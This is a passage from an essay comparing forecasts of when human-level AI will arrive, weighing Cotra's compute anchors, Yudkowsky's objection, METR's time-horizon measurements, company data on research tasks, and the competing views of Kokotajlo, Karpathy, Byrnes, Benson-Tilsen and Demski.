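The same model can also give very different dates with different inputs. Soon after Cotra's spreadsheet came out, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on the *AI 2027* scenario, set each input to his own estimate and got a median of about 2030. Critics say this shows that people choose inputs to fit the date they already believe. Kokotajlo replied that using the model had changed his intuitions, though he accepts that intuition is still central.

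Alexander's strongest evidence is that the corrected model gives 2030, which matches what many forecasters now think. But he and Kokotajlo both worked on *AI 2027*, so the agreement is partly among people who share assumptions. More importantly, only the growth of effective computation has had a proper test. Nobody has yet built transformative AI, so nobody knows whether any of the anchors correctly estimates the computation required.

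### Yudkowsky's objection to anchors

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky had objected to the missing requirement. He presents the objection as an imaginary argument with Hans Moravec, a roboticist who in 1988 forecast human-level AI for about 2010. Moravec had estimated from the retina that a brain performs 10^13 operations per second, and he expected supercomputers to reach that speed around then. They reached it in 2008, and human-level AI did not follow.

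Yudkowsky says the date depends on three things. In symbols, let C(t) be the computation available in year t, K(t) what people know about building minds, and R(K) the computation they need at that level of knowledge. AI arrives when

C(t) ≥ R(K(t))

The computation available (C) can be read off a graph. Knowledge of how to build AI (K) is hard to measure, and "we know almost nothing" about how much computation human-level AI would require at a given level of knowledge (R). A brain does not settle R, because it shows only how much computation one design needs. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second and use about half a million times more energy than the physical minimum, so Yudkowsky is confident that someone who knew enough could build an equally capable mind with less computation. Cotra in effect replaced R(K(t)), the requirement as knowledge changes over time, with a fixed starting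 value that falls by a steady factor as methods improve.

Since 2020 the steady factor has worked better than Yudkowsky's argument would suggest, although it was much larger than Cotra thought. Yudkowsky expected a paradigm change to make such curves irrelevant, and Alexander thinks none has happened. Critics reply that the reasoning models of 2024, which spend more computation on each answer, are such a change. They disagree partly about how large a change must be to count as a new paradigm. By present expectations, Yudkowsky came closer than Cotra on dates. He offered few numbers, but he did make an even bet on 2030, which Alexander describes as not entirely serious.

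### Forecasts of different events

Current forecasts of human-level AI often refer to different achievements. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article on whether such predictions can be scored, compares two of them. The *State of AI Report 2026*, by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicts "AGI 2027" (artificial general intelligence) without defining it. LEAP, a panel of experts and experienced forecasters, predicts when a system will beat the top tenth of professionals at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person. Its median is 2050, assuming that such a system arrives this century. Some of the 23-year gap between the two forecasts comes from the definition.

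Forecasting records partly support the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts against 18 months of progress. Forecasters with excellent records in geopolitics had expected much too little progress, AI experts did somewhat better, and Todd's own trend forecasts were also too slow. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading "six months" from them as six to eighteen. But most of these forecasts were about models' test performance, and the remaining disputes are largely about whether success on tests carries over to whole jobs.

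### The measurements of 2026

The best-known measurement comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on programming, security and machine learning tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. According to Wiblin, this time horizon doubled every seven months until mid-2024 and every four months since. By 2026 the test had too few long tasks to measure the best models reliably, and METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable.

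Wiblin describes other limits. The tasks are clearly specified and involve programming, which models do best. The people METR timed were new to the code, and someone who knew it might need a tenth as long. A horizon at 50% success also hides differences between tasks. METR's rule of thumb is that, among tasks of that length, a model always completes a third, sometimes completes another third, and never completes the rest. Repeated attempts help only with the tasks it sometimes completes, so a company couldn't leave all tasks of that length to the model.

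Models look much less capable in data from inside companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Ramez Naam, November 2026) uses figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own research work. At an 80% success rate, models handle tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam raised the OpenAI figure to allow for unclear requests and faulty tools. Predictions from METR's trend are 41 times too high for Google and 33 times too high for OpenAI.

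A fixed gap would matter little, because a factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months at the recent rate. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing. In September he read OpenAI's first release of these data as flat. The longer series from November rises somewhat between June and October, but far less than the trend predicts. Researchers may be giving models harder work as the models improve, which would hide some of the progress. Even so, AI has to master these tasks before it can take over AI research, so they are more relevant than METR's tests to forecasting when that will happen.

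Models do better on unfamiliar puzzles. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive environments that come without instructions, and people can solve all of them. In March 2026 the best model scored 0.5%. In September the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software, which is the fair comparison with other models. It scored 99.9% with software that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory. The gap between these two scores shows how much a result can depend on the tools around a model, but even the lower score is a large rise in six months.

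### If text and reinforcement learning are enough

The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, expects present methods to automate AI research, after which AI would improve itself. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe how this could happen. They chose 2027 because they considered it the most likely year, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* a serious weakness in relying on METR's horizons. Nobody knows what horizon a system needs before a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI, or whether any finite horizon is enough. They now prefer to extrapolate uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they track the uplift minus 1. If programmers work twice as fast today and that quantity doubles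 every six months, they will work three times as fast in six months and five times as fast in a year. This method avoids having to choose a horizon, but it needs an accurate estimate of uplift, and people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

The group's forecast dates moved much earlier in November, after METR published a report on Anthropic, as Mowshowitz describes in *Quickly, There's No Time*. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Eli Lifland moved his median for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027. Everyone in the group now expects one in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down, and they give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little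 under 50%.

The companies say similar things. Kokotajlo and colleagues noted in April 2025 that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all expected AGI within five years. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* sets a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher. According to a personal blog post, *2027*, Google's chief executive told investors in October that AI was already speeding up the training and release of its models. The post also reports that in November OpenAI rated a newer model's capacity for self-improvement as "High". These companies know their models best, but they also have an incentive to impress investors.

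Progress is about five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario by METR's estimate, but according to Naam's data, the scenario overestimates the length of real research tasks by a factor of more than 100. Both could be true if AI speeds up research by doing many short tasks, but the scenario also requires the models to take over the long ones.

The cause of Anthropic's acceleration is also in dispute. Naam points out that the company was partly catching up with its rivals, and he cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who attribute much of the change to greater spending. Wiblin had noticed earlier that Anthropic's own index jumped when the company trained Mythos, a much larger model, then rose at its previous rate for two months, even though staff were using Mythos in their research. METR's later investigation covered a longer period and is stronger evidence, but Anthropic had METR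 remove the most convincing details from the public version.

Even fully automating research staff might not speed up research much if chips are the bottleneck. Wiblin reports a researcher's remark that some PhD work that took a year a decade ago now takes an afternoon. Despite such improved tools, the field's rate of progress has stayed roughly constant, perhaps because the remaining problems are harder. An AI that chose better experiments would help more than one that wrote code faster.

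### If models must learn on the job

Karpathy and Patel think the present recipe is missing something, above all the ability to keep learning from work. In October 2025 Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and expected them to take about a decade, which implies the mid-2030s. Two months later, after trying new programming agents, he wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer". He was describing the effect on programming and could still expect human-level AI to take years, though Wiblin calls this a complete reversal. Patel bets that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than it is now, which is easier to test.

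The agents that changed Karpathy's mind count against the strong form of this view. Wiblin found no sign of progress on continual learning, world models or the other supposed obstacles. More data and computation had made errors rarer at each step, until giving an agent a long task became quicker than doing it oneself. In May 2026, an OpenAI model also disproved a well-known conjecture about distances between points. The model worked through possible approaches and used a technique from a distant branch of mathematics, without needing a new way of learning.

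Running a business has been much harder for the models. Andon Labs put AI agents in charge of a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco. The café's agent hired two baristas and arranged electricity and broadband, but it also ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no way to cook them, and sometimes missed the deadline for ordering food. Two months after opening, the café had $2,000 left of its $18,000. The shop's balance fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of rent. These losses are weak evidence, because many human owners also lose money in their first months. The repeated ordering mistakes are better evidence for Patel's view, because a new employee would soon stop making them.

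Results on simulated work are similar. Over a year, newer models raised the typical final balance of a virtual vending machine business that starts with $500 from about $1,000 to $10,000, but the test's designers think a good human player could make more than $60,000. On AA-Briefcase, which covers a month of office work, the best model in July completed every part of a task only about 3% of the time. Nobody knows whether models are improving more slowly at messy work than at well-specified work, since no common scale measures both. If the gap is closing, this camp's forecast dates are too late, even if its diagnosis is right.

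### If the right algorithm is still missing

Byrnes expects human-level AI to come from a brain-like algorithm, not from language models. He usually says that it is "probably 5 to 25 years" away, which means 2030 to 2050 counting from 2025. Once such an algorithm does anything impressive, he expects superintelligence within two years, after perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of further research.

He reasons that a language model becomes useful early because it copies human abilities, but then has difficulty exceeding them. A learner without that help would have to work out language and science for itself, as AlphaZero did with chess. For most of its development, language models would be better at everything it could do, so few people would pay attention to it. By the time it was clearly useful, it would already have done most of the learning needed to reach human level, and a little more training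 might take it well beyond.

Progress in language models is weak evidence against this, because Byrnes accepts that they will be very useful. But he predicts that they will never found and run a billion-dollar company by themselves, and that they will help find the new method only in the way a search engine would. The café is consistent with the first prediction. METR's estimate that AI has doubled Anthropic's pace makes the second look less likely, because no search engine has sped up a laboratory that much. Byrnes could answer that Anthropic is getting faster at improving language models, which in his view is the wrong research.

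Neuroscientists have long looked for the missing algorithm without finding it. If language models fail, one reason to expect it within ten years anyway is that experiments have become cheap. In 2025 a training run of 3 × 10^23 FLOP, within a factor of a few of Cotra's figure for a human lifetime, cost about $200,000, and the price may fall to $30,000 within five years. Small groups could then test many ideas at that scale. This makes a discovery more likely, but it is no basis for predicting the year.

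Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* discusses how new the method would have to be. Alexander arranges past advances as a family tree: neural networks in the 1950s, deep learning around 2010, the transformer in 2017 and reasoning models in 2024. If human-level AI needs a change as large as the transformer, the recent record suggests a wait of years rather than generations. The argument does not apply to Byrnes's version of the claim, because the algorithm he has in mind would branch off much earlier in the tree.

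### If nobody can justify a confident date

Benson-Tilsen sees no strong evidence that researchers have most of the algorithmic ideas they need, so he thinks forecasters should spread their probability over a long period, and he offers no alternative date. He gives less than a 4% chance that the laboratories' current work leads to AGI by 2030. Demski's estimate for the same year was 60%. Benson-Tilsen would have disagreed with an estimate of 15% but would not have found it strange.

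Demski is confident partly because developers have changed course quickly, adding training on human ratings and then on checked answers within a few years. He compares research to a game in which a developer can try again after every miss, and thinks that models only have to become good enough to speed up the next attempt. Benson-Tilsen replies that researchers with ten times as much free time don't have important ideas ten times as fast, and that most people never have one.

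He doubts that automation will more than double the speed of the research that matters. METR's estimate of a doubling at Anthropic does not directly test this, because he explicitly set aside how fast companies can do "whatever they're currently doing". The rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores counts more against his view, since poor performance on new tasks was one of his main pieces of evidence. He could still say that solving an unfamiliar puzzle takes much less originality than inventing a new science.

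The end of 2030 will be a better test. If AGI has arrived by then through the laboratories' current methods, Demski will have given that outcome at least 15 times Benson-Tilsen's probability. If it hasn't, Benson-Tilsen will have given that outcome about 2.4 times Demski's probability (96% against 40%). Another four years without AGI would therefore be only moderate evidence for long timelines. Demski would then also have a second reason to lower his yearly estimates, because he expects the rapid growth in computation to have ended.
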